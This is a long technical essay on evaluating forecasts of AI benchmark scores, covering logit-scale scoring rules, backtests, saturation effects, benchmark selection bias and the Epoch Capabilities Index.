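Converting scores to logits can change which forecast has the better CRPS, unlike with the log score. This is because, as Allen and colleagues prove, the CRPS of a transformed forecast equals the CRPS on the original scale with each threshold weighted by the slope of the transformation at that point. For the logit, the weight is 1/(z(1 − z)), where z is the threshold as a fraction, so it is 4 at 50 percent, 11 at 90 and 101 at 99. A mistake about whether a model will pass 99 percent therefore counts about 25 times as much as the same mistake about 50 percent when the CRPS is computed in logits.

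Meteorologists use such weights to focus on rare events. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same result to compare forecasts of extreme weather.

The weight grows without limit near 100 percent, so the CRPS in logits can't score a forecast that puts any probability on exactly 100 percent. The logit of 100 percent is infinite, which makes the CRPS infinite for any outcome below 100. Bosse and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, where intervals that reached zero became excessively wide on the logarithmic scale.

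In Bosse and colleagues' data, changing the scale rarely changed how models ranked on a single forecast. Rankings changed much more when scores were averaged over many forecasts, because large counts dominated the average on the original scale. Benchmarks in the middle of the scale have a similar effect on an average taken in points. Suppose a forecaster's distribution is exactly right and has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. Bosse and colleagues' approximation then gives an expected CRPS of 0.17 logits at any score, which is about 4.2 points at 50 percent and 0.8 points at 95 percent. The benchmark at 50 percent therefore has about five times the influence on the average in points.

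### Weights that depend on the outcome

Converting forecast scores from points to logits by dividing each by y(1 − y), where y is the outcome, rewards dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks the next benchmark score is equally likely to be 90 or 98 percent. The division gives an outcome of 98 about 4.6 times the weight of an outcome of 90, so the forecaster would get the best expected result by assigning 98 a probability of 82 percent.

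Selecting benchmarks by their outcomes has the same flaw. If a tester scores forecasts only for benchmarks that ended above 95 percent, forecasters who always predict high scores will look good. Allen and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, a term from earlier work on extreme events. Choosing benchmarks by their scores at the forecast origin avoids the problem.

Bosse and colleagues' general rule is that a transformation is safe if the tester applies it to both the forecast and the outcome before scoring, and if it doesn't depend on the forecast or on anything unknown at the time of the forecast. The second condition is another reason to fix the ceiling in advance.

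### A backtest of 98th-percentile curves

Some of the evidence for sigmoids in earlier sections came from Zhang and colleagues' curves for the top 2 percent of models. These curves are forecasts of the 98th percentile, and Zhang and colleagues used pinball loss to fit and score them.

The curve estimates the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because a maximum rises with the number of models tested and depends on outliers. In one example, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83 percent on BBH, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36 percent. Such a gap may come from leaked questions. Because the curve estimates the 98th percentile, it isn't a forecast of the frontier score. If 1,000 models come out, about 20 should score above the curve.

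At the 98th percentile, a model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 points of pinball loss, and a model 10 points below adds 0.2. Zhang and colleagues slightly smoothed the loss around zero to make fitting easier, and their results barely changed over a wide range of smoothing settings.

They divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted on one period and tested on the next, which gave three tests for each of six benchmarks. They compared the sigmoid with a single constant, a constant for each band of compute, and a flexible curve called a spline.

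Besides pinball loss, they measured coverage, the share of models at or below the curve. The coverage error is the actual coverage minus 98 percent. The table shows average results, with the size of the coverage error measured within bands of compute.

| Curve | Pinball loss, next period (points) | Coverage error, period fitted (points) | Coverage error, next period (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.62 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
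| Binned constants | 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Spline | 0.49 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.49 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The sigmoid had the best coverage on later models, though its lead over the spline was small. The binned constants were the most accurate in the period they were fitted to but lost more accuracy in the next. Pinball loss separates the last three curves less clearly. Most models score well below the 98th percentile, so much of the loss comes from ordinary models that would be far from any reasonable curve.

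Coverage of the 98th percentile is itself a bounded score. It can be at most 2 points too high, when no model scores above the curve, but up to 98 points too low. An average error of 2.2 points therefore means that coverage was too low in at least some bands. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the error stayed within 2 points. An error of −2 points means that 4 percent of models scored above the curve, twice the intended share.

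Coverage was too low mainly on MATH Lvl 5 in the earliest test, and less so on IFEval. The largest errors were in a few middle and high compute bands. Better training methods could explain why newer models beat the curve.

The tests stayed within the range of compute already fitted, so they don't show how well the curves extend to larger training runs. The models were also not all independent. In the last period, for example, 197 of them were variants of Llama 3 8B, so one improvement to that family could affect many scores at once.

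Zhang and colleagues later tested about 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions on MATH Lvl 5. This is weaker evidence than the coverage errors, because a curve that is far too high would also lie above those scores.

### Human forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the research group that created the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics problems commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted what the best scores on several benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

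The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3 and about 68 percent, so the errors in logits were −1.94 and −0.47. The MATH record was 6.9 percent when the contest began, so the forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 logits, and the actual gain was 2.61. Both benchmark scores fell far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions.

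The MATH error depended heavily on the resolution date. The 50.3 percent result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, and the previous record was about 7 percent. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been 5.7 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One participant thought this limit might have caused the MMLU result to fall outside his 90 percent interval, but said the MATH result would probably have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway. Another group of forecasters, who had no such limit, put 50.3 percent at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

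In July 2022, the research group's leader published his own forecast distributions for June 2023. The MATH record reached 69.6 percent, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record reached 86.4 percent, the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd had similar distributions. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution.

An outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution is the same whether scores are expressed in points or logits, and so is the difference between two forecasts' log scores. If a forecaster's distributions are right, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles in the long run. Two outcomes near the middle are consistent with this, but they would also be likely if the distributions were much too wide.

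The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) to forecast later scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities.

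| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.77 |

On average, the experts assigned about 2.6 times as much probability to the results. Each probability depends on the range of scores that counts as the result.

Three benchmarks are a small sample, and progress on all three may have had the same causes. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a forecast of no change or a simple trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, but the MATH and MMLU questions were of neither kind.

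### Why coverage says little near 100 percent

Coverage measures only whether an outcome fell inside an interval, so it is the same in points and logits. Switching to logits therefore can't fix its weaknesses near the ceiling.

In the tournament, the AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80 percent and their 95th percentile was 95. Barnett's Metaculus question, which closed on 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8 percent. The tournament had its own resolution rules, but by the Metaculus figure, the outcome was 0.2 points below the experts' 95th percentile. The forecast would therefore pass a coverage test, even though its median was 14.8 points (1.52 logits) too low and the actual odds were 4.6 times the forecast odds.

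The problem is worse when an interval ends at 100. A frontier score can't fall, so if the record is 96 percent, an interval from 96 to 100 is certain to contain the outcome. The forecaster could call it an 80 or 99 percent interval without knowing anything else about the benchmark.

Intervals that are certain to contain the outcome can also hide failures elsewhere. Suppose a tester checks 80 percent intervals on ten benchmarks. On five nearly saturated ones, every interval runs from the current record to 100 and contains the outcome. On the other five, only three intervals do. Overall coverage is 80 percent, but it is only 60 percent on the benchmarks where the forecasts could fail. Reporting coverage separately for benchmarks that started high and low would reveal this, but five benchmarks per group would provide only weak evidence. Even with ten independent outcomes, the coverage of a correct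 80 percent interval has a standard error of 13 points.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) points out that an AI agent's estimates of its own chances of success can match its success rate on average without distinguishing the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

The interval score adds a charge for width. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* gives the formula for an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

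interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score. If the record is 96 percent, the interval from 96 to 100 always scores 4. An interval from 97 to 99 scores 2 if the outcome is 98, and 4 if the outcome is 99.2. The more informative interval can score better, but by at most 2 points. In logits, the interval that ends at 100 is infinitely wide. Ending it at 99.9 makes it 3.73 logits wide, compared with 1.12 for the interval from 97 to 99.

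## How saturation hides forecast failures

An interval that runs from the current record to 100 percent always contains the outcome, so its accuracy is uninformative. Average errors can be just as uninformative when scores are high. A forecaster who misjudges the speed of progress by the same amount every year can still have a shrinking error in percentage points as scores approach 100 percent.

Suppose a benchmark score starts at 80 percent, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100. It gains 2 logits a year, but was forecast to gain 1.

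| Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Logit error | Forecast wrong answers per actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.58 | 96.73 | −5.1 | −1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 96.73 | 99.54 | −2.8 | −2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 98.77 | 99.94 | −1.2 | −3 | 20 |

The forecast's error grows by 1 logit every year, because the forecaster underestimated the speed of progress and the mistake adds up. By the third year, the forecast implies 20 times as many wrong answers as the model gives. Yet when the error is measured in percentage points, the forecast looks more than four times as accurate three years ahead as one year ahead.

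The same mistake is much more visible when the score starts lower, even though the logit errors are the same as before. If the score starts at 20 percent, it reaches 64.9 percent after a year while the forecast reaches only 40.5 percent, a miss of 24.4 points. The miss grows to 28.3 points in the second year, then falls to 15.6 in the third and 2.6 in the fifth.

The late fall in error has little to do with the quality of the forecast. Once the actual score is practically 100 percent, the error is the share of wrong answers that the forecast still predicts. If the forecast rises by one logit a year, that share shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each year, no matter how early the benchmark actually saturated.

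### Scoring after both curves have flattened

Any forecast that eventually approaches 100 percent will look accurate if the tester waits long enough. Five years after starting at 80 percent, the slow forecast is only 0.17 percentage points too low, although its logit error has reached −5. A tester who averages over a longer period includes more of these easy years.

Navabi and Takoudis (2026) describe this problem in chemistry in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*. They study curves that rise from zero and level off, such as the amount of gas a surface holds as pressure increases. They argue against using RMSE over the whole range because most of the range is flat. RMSE then depends mostly on how accurately the final level is predicted and barely reflects errors on the rise.

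This can favour the wrong forecast. For example, another forecast for the benchmark score that starts at 20 percent might get the speed exactly right but put the ceiling at 90 percent instead of 100, so that it is always nine tenths of the actual score. The table gives each forecast's mean absolute error in points, using one score per year.

| Forecast | Years 1 to 3 | Years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
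| Half the true speed, ceiling of 100 | 22.8 | 7.9 |
| True speed, ceiling of 90 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

The rival forecast is far better over the first three years, when nearly all the progress happens. But the slow forecast does better over the full ten years, because both it and the actual score are close to 100 for most of that time.

Navabi and Takoudis instead measure the error at nineteen points along the rise, where the true curve reaches 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 95 percent of its final level. A benchmark tester can choose a few score levels in advance and check the forecast on the date the actual score reaches each one. For the slow forecast that starts at 20 percent, the errors are −2.6 points when the actual score is 25 percent, −16.7 at 50, −28.6 at 75 and −26.5 at 95. The average excludes the flat years that follow.

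Another option is to measure how late the forecast reaches each level. Starting from 80 percent, the actual score reaches 95 percent after about nine months and the forecast takes twice as long, so it is nine months late. At 99 percent the forecast is 19 months late, even though its error in points is smaller.

Delays are hard to measure where a curve is nearly flat, because a small error in height becomes a large error in time. In one of Navabi and Takoudis' simulated experiments, the true curve reached the 95 percent mark at 2.0 seconds. The fitted curve was too low there by an average of 4 percent of the final level, and the estimated time was an average of 0.60 seconds late. At the halfway mark, the average timing error was under 0.02 seconds.

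Their simulations also give the true curve at every point, whereas a benchmark record moves in jumps. When the SWE-bench Verified record went from 80.9 to 93.9 percent in April 2026, it passed 85 and 90 on the same day, so checking both levels adds little evidence beyond checking one. Some benchmarks won't reach the higher levels before the backtest ends, and leaving those levels out would remove forecasts that were too high. The tester should therefore also report errors at fixed dates.

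### Averages over many finished benchmarks

Suppose a backtest covers ten benchmarks. Eight were nearly saturated at the forecast origin, and the forecasts for them miss by 1 point each. The forecasts for the other two miss by 20 points each. The mean absolute error is (8 × 1 + 2 × 20)/10, or 4.8 points, which looks small even though the method failed on both benchmarks where a large error was possible. Adding thirty more nearly saturated benchmarks with 1-point errors would lower the average to about 2 points.

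All four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey started below 72 percent, so no nearly saturated benchmarks lowered its average error. The median forecasts had a mean absolute error of 10.1 points. If the survey had also included eight nearly saturated benchmarks, each with a forecast error of 1 point, the mean would have been 4.0 points, even though the forecasters would have understood AI progress no better.

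In their study of predicting missing benchmark scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that guessing another model's score takes little skill if a benchmark is so easy that nearly all models score near 100 percent, or so hard that nearly all score near 0. A low error on such a benchmark may reflect the narrow spread of scores more than the skill of the method.

One of their own tests includes predictions that cannot be wrong. They predicted the scores of 27 newly released models after revealing one, five or ten of each model's scores to the method. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one revealed score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten, but the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten puts ten zeros among the 25 errors, so the median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. With one revealed score, it is the twelfth-smallest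 of 24. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the added zeros, though revealing more scores probably does help too.

A median also hides rare large misses. The median error in the ten-benchmark example is 1 point, and it would still be 1 point if the two bad forecasts had missed by 60. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use medians because a few large misses would dominate the mean, which is reasonable for describing a typical prediction. Spangher and colleagues, who forecast how scores rise as a prompt gains instructions, found median errors of about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their largest errors were 0.43 for a power law and 2.1 for a levelling-off curve, both from fits to only five points. They conclude that the backtest supports a claim about the median error but does not guarantee anything about the worst case. A tester who reports a median should also report the largest misses.

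### When "no change" looks excellent

Near the ceiling, a forecast that repeats the latest score is hard to beat by much, even though it requires no theory of AI progress. In the example that starts at 80 percent, the record at the end of the second year is 99.54 percent. A no-change forecast made then misses the following year's score by only 0.4 points, although the score gains 2 logits.

A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.8 points on GPQA Diamond between December 2025 and September 2026, and by 47 points on Cybench in 2025. An error of 3 points would therefore be slightly worse than forecasting no change on GPQA Diamond, but far better on Cybench.

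Comparing each method with a no-change forecast on the same cases solves part of the problem. But if the comparison is in percentage points, the slow forecast still appears to improve with time. The table again uses the original forecast origin, where the score is 80 percent.

| Years ahead | Forecast error, points | No-change error, points | Ratio in points | Ratio in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
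| 1 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 19.5 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 19.9 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The forecaster expected half of the actual progress, so the forecast error in logits is 0.50 times the no-change error every year. In percentage points, the forecast seems to remove 94 percent of the no-change error by year three. This happens because the no-change error stops growing when the score reaches the ceiling, while the forecast keeps rising toward the actual score.

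A weaker baseline makes a method look even better. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions and forecast each model's results on later questions. The usual practice is to average a model's results over all past questions. Compared with that average, repeating only the latest result cut the mean absolute error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. For monthly forecasts, every time-series method they tried did better than repeating the latest result.

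Thomas and colleagues studied fixed models on changing questions, so a score could go up or down. A frontier score only rises, which makes its historical average an even worse baseline. In the worked example, the scores up to year two average 92.1 percent. Using that average as the forecast for year three gives an error of 7.8 points, about 20 times the error of forecasting no change, so almost any method would beat the average.

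### Benchmarks dropped or added because of how they turned out

Investors have long known that the choice of what to test can bias a backtest. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) classifies selecting stocks by their results over the full period as look-ahead bias, because the selection uses knowledge of the future.

The effect of survivorship bias can be large. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) backtested a trading strategy on an index of small Indian companies. The strategy returned 26.2 percent a year on the 252 companies in the index at the end of the period, but 21.2 percent on all 1,437 companies that had belonged to it during the period. The companies that had left included some that went bankrupt, but also successful firms that had grown too large for the index.

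Benchmarks can fall out of use when models become too good at them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected the benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They found scores for 61 models on AIME 2025, but for only ten on GSM8K and four on HumanEval, two older tests. The average GSM8K score, weighted toward stronger models, was about 92 percent. They kept 158 of their initial 416 benchmarks, partly because they required scores from at least three models. That is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but a backtest using the same list would depend on what developers later chose to report.

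Suppose two benchmarks both start at 20 percent, and each is forecast to gain 1 logit a year, which would bring it to 83.4 percent after three years. One matches its forecast, while the other gains 2 logits a year and reaches 99.0 percent, and developers stop reporting it. A tester who checks only benchmarks still in use will find no forecast error, because the data no longer include the benchmark whose forecast missed by 15.6 points.

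Adding benchmarks afterwards can have a similar effect. A new benchmark attracts attention partly because current models do badly on it, so a list compiled today tends to include tasks on which progress has been slow, which favors forecasters who expected slow progress. Adding only saturated benchmarks is a different mistake, because it fills the average with small errors.

Replacing a benchmark with a harder version also changes the size of forecast errors. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and found a slope of 1.31 in raw scores, so a 10-point gap on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. The same misjudgement would therefore tend to produce a larger error in points on MMLU-Pro. In logits the slope was 0.98, close to no change, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa calculates that six systems are enough to reliably detect only slopes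 that differ from 1 by about 25 percent or more. Treating the two tests as one continuous series is risky on either scale, and scoring each separately is safer.

### A saturation index

A tester needs some rule for deciding which benchmarks are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues propose an index based on the five best models. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best and n is the number of questions, then:

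R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by a measure of its noise. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The inner √n is the reduced number of questions mentioned in the section on sampling error.

A saturation index of at least 0.7 counts as high, and one of at least 0.9 counts as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those also reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent counted as saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

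If the top five models on a 500-question benchmark score between 97 and 99 percent, R is 0.48 and the index is 0.80, which counts as high. If they score between 40 and 42 percent instead, R is 0.14 and the index is 0.98, which counts as very high. In the second case, the top score could still rise by 58 points, so a forecast could easily fail.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found this pattern in real scores. Every mathematics benchmark with a high index had a best score close to perfect. Most of the writing benchmarks had best scores well below the maximum, yet all but one had a high index. Majumdar takes this as a sign that writing tasks have lower ceilings, because a good answer depends partly on taste. That may be right, but some of these benchmarks may only be stagnating, in Akhtar and colleagues' sense.

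The index also depends heavily on how it treats the number of questions. Using n instead of √n in the example with scores of 97 to 99 would cut the index from 0.80 (high) to 0.006 (very low). When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

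For a backtest, the scores' distance from the ceiling matters more than how tightly they cluster. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of frontier models that score within a chosen distance of the ceiling. With a distance of 5 points, it finds three saturated benchmarks in its data. In the two examples above, the share would be 100 percent for the benchmark with scores of 97 to 99 and zero for the one with scores of 40 to 42.

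Scores near a benchmark's ceiling may also reveal little about how models differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A forecaster who expected o3 to be no better than o1 would therefore have made almost no error on that test.

### Four checks on a backtest

To reveal the failures that saturation hides, the tester should settle the list of benchmarks at the forecast origin, report errors by distance from the ceiling, compare them with the errors of a no-change forecast, and count the cases where a large error was possible.

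Both versions of the worked example can be repeated with the origin moved forward a year at a time. At each origin, the forecaster knows the current record and again expects a gain of 1 logit over the next year, but the actual gain is 2 logits.

| Record at origin | Room below 100 | Forecast | Outcome | Error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 80.0 | 40.5 | 64.9 | −24.4 | −44.9 |
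| 64.9 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 93.2 | −9.8 | −28.3 |
| 80.0 | 20.0 | 91.6 | 96.7 | −5.1 | −16.7 |
| 93.2 | 6.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | −1.6 | −5.8 |
| 96.7 | 3.3 | 98.8 | 99.5 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 99.5 | 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The mean absolute error over all six cases is 7.0 points. A tester who had only the last three rows would report 0.8.

Both benchmarks stay in the backtest after they pass 99 percent, and each benchmark is excluded from forecast origins before its release. As a similar precaution, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the release window for their 27 new models before they looked at any prediction errors. They also required more than 20 published scores per model, some of which may have appeared long after the model's release. A stricter rule would use only what a forecaster could have known on the release date.

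Developers may stop reporting scores on a benchmark before the target date. The tester can then run the benchmark on a later model, or give a range for the error, which is better than removing the case. If the last known record is 93.2 percent and the forecast is 97.4, the outcome must lie between 93.2 and 100, because the record can't fall. The error, forecast minus outcome, is then between −2.6 and +4.2 points.

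The next table groups the six cases by how much room the score had left when the forecast was made, and compares the forecasts' mean absolute errors with those of a no-change forecast.

| Room at origin | Cases | Forecast, points | No change, points | Forecast, logits | No change, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points | 3 | 13.1 | 30.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 points or less | 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1 | 2 |

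The small errors come from cases where scores had little room to improve. Even a forecast of no progress would have an error of only 3 points in those cases (see the no-change column). Measured in logits, the forecaster made the same mistake in both groups, always predicting half of the actual gain.

Real logit errors will be less regular, especially in the lower row, where sampling error is large. The tester should check whether the difference between two methods in that row is larger than the sampling error before drawing conclusions from it.

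**Counting informative cases.** The room at the origin is the largest possible error for any forecast between the record and the ceiling. If the tester counts a case as informative when it has more than 10 points of room, three of the six cases in the example are informative. In the backtest with eight small misses and two large ones, at most two of the ten cases are informative, assuming the eight finished benchmarks were within 10 points of their ceilings. The average error is 20 points on those two cases, compared with 4.8 on all ten.

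The threshold of 10 points is a judgement, and short tests may need a higher one because 10 points of room on a 40-task benchmark is only four tasks. The count can also overstate the evidence. The first two rows of the six-case table come from the same benchmark in consecutive years, and whatever made progress faster than expected in the first year probably did so in the second too.

### If outcomes decide which cases to drop

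Deleting the saturated benchmarks and averaging the rest can bias the result as badly as saturation does if you choose which ones to delete based on their outcomes.

Suppose ten benchmarks all start at 80 percent, and a forecaster predicts that each will gain 1 logit and reach 91.6 percent. Five gain 2 logits and reach 96.7 percent, while the other five gain nothing. The forecasts are 1 logit too low for the first group and 1 logit too high for the second, so the average signed error is zero. If the tester drops every benchmark that ended above 95 percent as saturated, only the five that did not improve remain, and the forecaster appears to overestimate progress by 1 logit, or 11.6 percentage points, every time.

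The rule has removed exactly the cases in which progress was faster than expected. In the six-case table, it would also drop the benchmark that rose from 80.0 to 96.7 percent. That case was informative because the score could still rise 20 points at the forecast origin, and it looks saturated only in hindsight.

Selecting benchmarks by their score at the forecast origin avoids this. All ten started at 80 percent, so the rule either keeps them all or drops them all, regardless of their later scores, and the selection doesn't bias the average signed error.

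The same issue arises with scores near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded benchmarks from their main comparison if every model in a family scored zero. They also excluded those on which every model scored above zero, because their method was meant for cases where the small models give no trend to extrapolate.

Leaving out the all-zero benchmarks is reasonable, because many correct forecasts of zero would make any cautious method look accurate. But the rule checks the scores of every model, including the large models whose scores the method was supposed to predict. When the small models all score zero, a forecaster can't know whether the large ones will too. If they do, the rule drops the case, along with any forecast that wrongly predicted a rise. A rule based only on the small models' scores would keep those wrong forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues limit the problem by reporting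 results for every combination of model family and benchmark in an appendix.

Even a rule based on the origin needs a ceiling that the tester has fixed in advance. At the end of 2025, the SWE-bench Verified record was 80.9 percent, which left 19.1 points of room under a ceiling of 100 but only 9.1 under a ceiling of 90. A rule that requires 10 points of room would therefore keep the benchmark with the higher ceiling and drop it with the lower one. The lower ceiling would have excluded one of the larger surprises of the following year, a 13-point rise in the record in April 2026.

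It is usually better to put cases with little room in a separate row than to delete them, because they can still matter to someone who plans around failures. In the third year of the first example, the forecast was only 1.2 points too low, but a company that relied on it would have prepared for about 12 failures in every 1,000 tasks when fewer than one occurred.

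## Scoring on a capability scale built from many benchmarks

When models score near 100 percent on a benchmark, it can't show how much better the next model is, but a harder benchmark often can. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability. The index has no maximum, so a forecaster can extrapolate it past the point where any one benchmark saturates and measure the error in index points.

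The index uses the sigmoid link between ability and score from the section on logit errors:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

As before, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together, using only benchmark scores. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

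The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

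| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The logit of the expected score is α(C − D), so errors convert easily between the two scales:

logit error = α × index error

A forecast that is one logit too high is 12.5 index points too high on WeirdML but only 4.8 on ARC-AGI.

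### Ability estimates near a ceiling

Suppose we know a benchmark's difficulty and slope and want to infer a model's ability from its score. Actual scores scatter around the curve, and the effect of that noise depends on how steep the curve is. At a score of p, the curve rises by α × p(1 − p) per index point, so:

uncertainty in ability ≈ noise / (α × p(1 − p))

In a toy model from May 2026 that used Epoch AI's public code, a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 implied an index of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95 percent implied 176, plus or minus 4.

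Going from 50 to 95 percent takes 2.94 logits and 14.4 index points, so the slope is about 0.204 logits per index point. At 50 percent, the curve rises by 5.1 percentage points per index point, so an uncertainty of 0.75 index points corresponds to noise of 3.8 percentage points. At 95 percent, the curve rises by only 0.97 percentage points per index point, so the same noise corresponds to an uncertainty of about 4 index points.

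The toy model's authors warn that the noise isn't really constant. Scores vary less near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle, so they trust the model most for middling scores. Epoch AI now lets the noise shrink towards both ends:

noise at p = 2 × (noise at 50 percent) × √(p(1 − p))

The table applies both assumptions to the toy model's curve.

| Score | Implied index | Uncertainty, constant noise | Uncertainty, shrinking noise |
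|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 168.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 176.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 184.1 | 19 | 3.8 |

Shrinking noise cuts the uncertainty at 95 percent by more than half, but it still grows without limit as the score approaches 100.

The range is also lopsided, although "give or take 4" implies that it is symmetric. With constant noise of 3.8 points, a score of 95 percent could reasonably have been anything from 91.2 to 98.8 percent, which corresponds to an index between 173 and 183. The estimate is 3 points above the bottom of that range and 7 below the top.

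Small gaps between leading models should be interpreted with the same care. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead on the index with 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Based on FrontierMath Tier 4 alone, the difference between two models scoring about 50 percent would have an uncertainty of 1.1 index points. Using many benchmarks reduces this uncertainty, but a one-point lead is still small.

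### How a harder benchmark takes over

As Epoch AI explains, models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the middle of any one benchmark's range. An index therefore has to use a succession of benchmarks.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 160. Both have a slope of 0.2 and constant noise of 3 percentage points. The last column combines the two ability estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

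| Index | Easy score | Hard score | Uncertainty from easy | Uncertainty from hard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 140 | 88.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| 145 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 150 | 98.2 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 160 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 61 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The combined estimate weights each benchmark by one over its squared uncertainty. The easy benchmark gets 97 percent of the weight at an index of 140, and the hard one gets 97 percent at 150, so nobody has to decide when to switch between them. The estimate is least precise at 145, where scores are near 100 percent on the easy benchmark and near 0 on the hard one, so a third benchmark of intermediate difficulty would help most there.

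Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it can compare models even as individual benchmarks saturate. The comparison works only while some benchmarks are still in their informative range. If the hard benchmark in the example also saturated, the combined estimate would be as uncertain as any single saturated score. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent of the usable range. It also uses an included model's other scores, clipped to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

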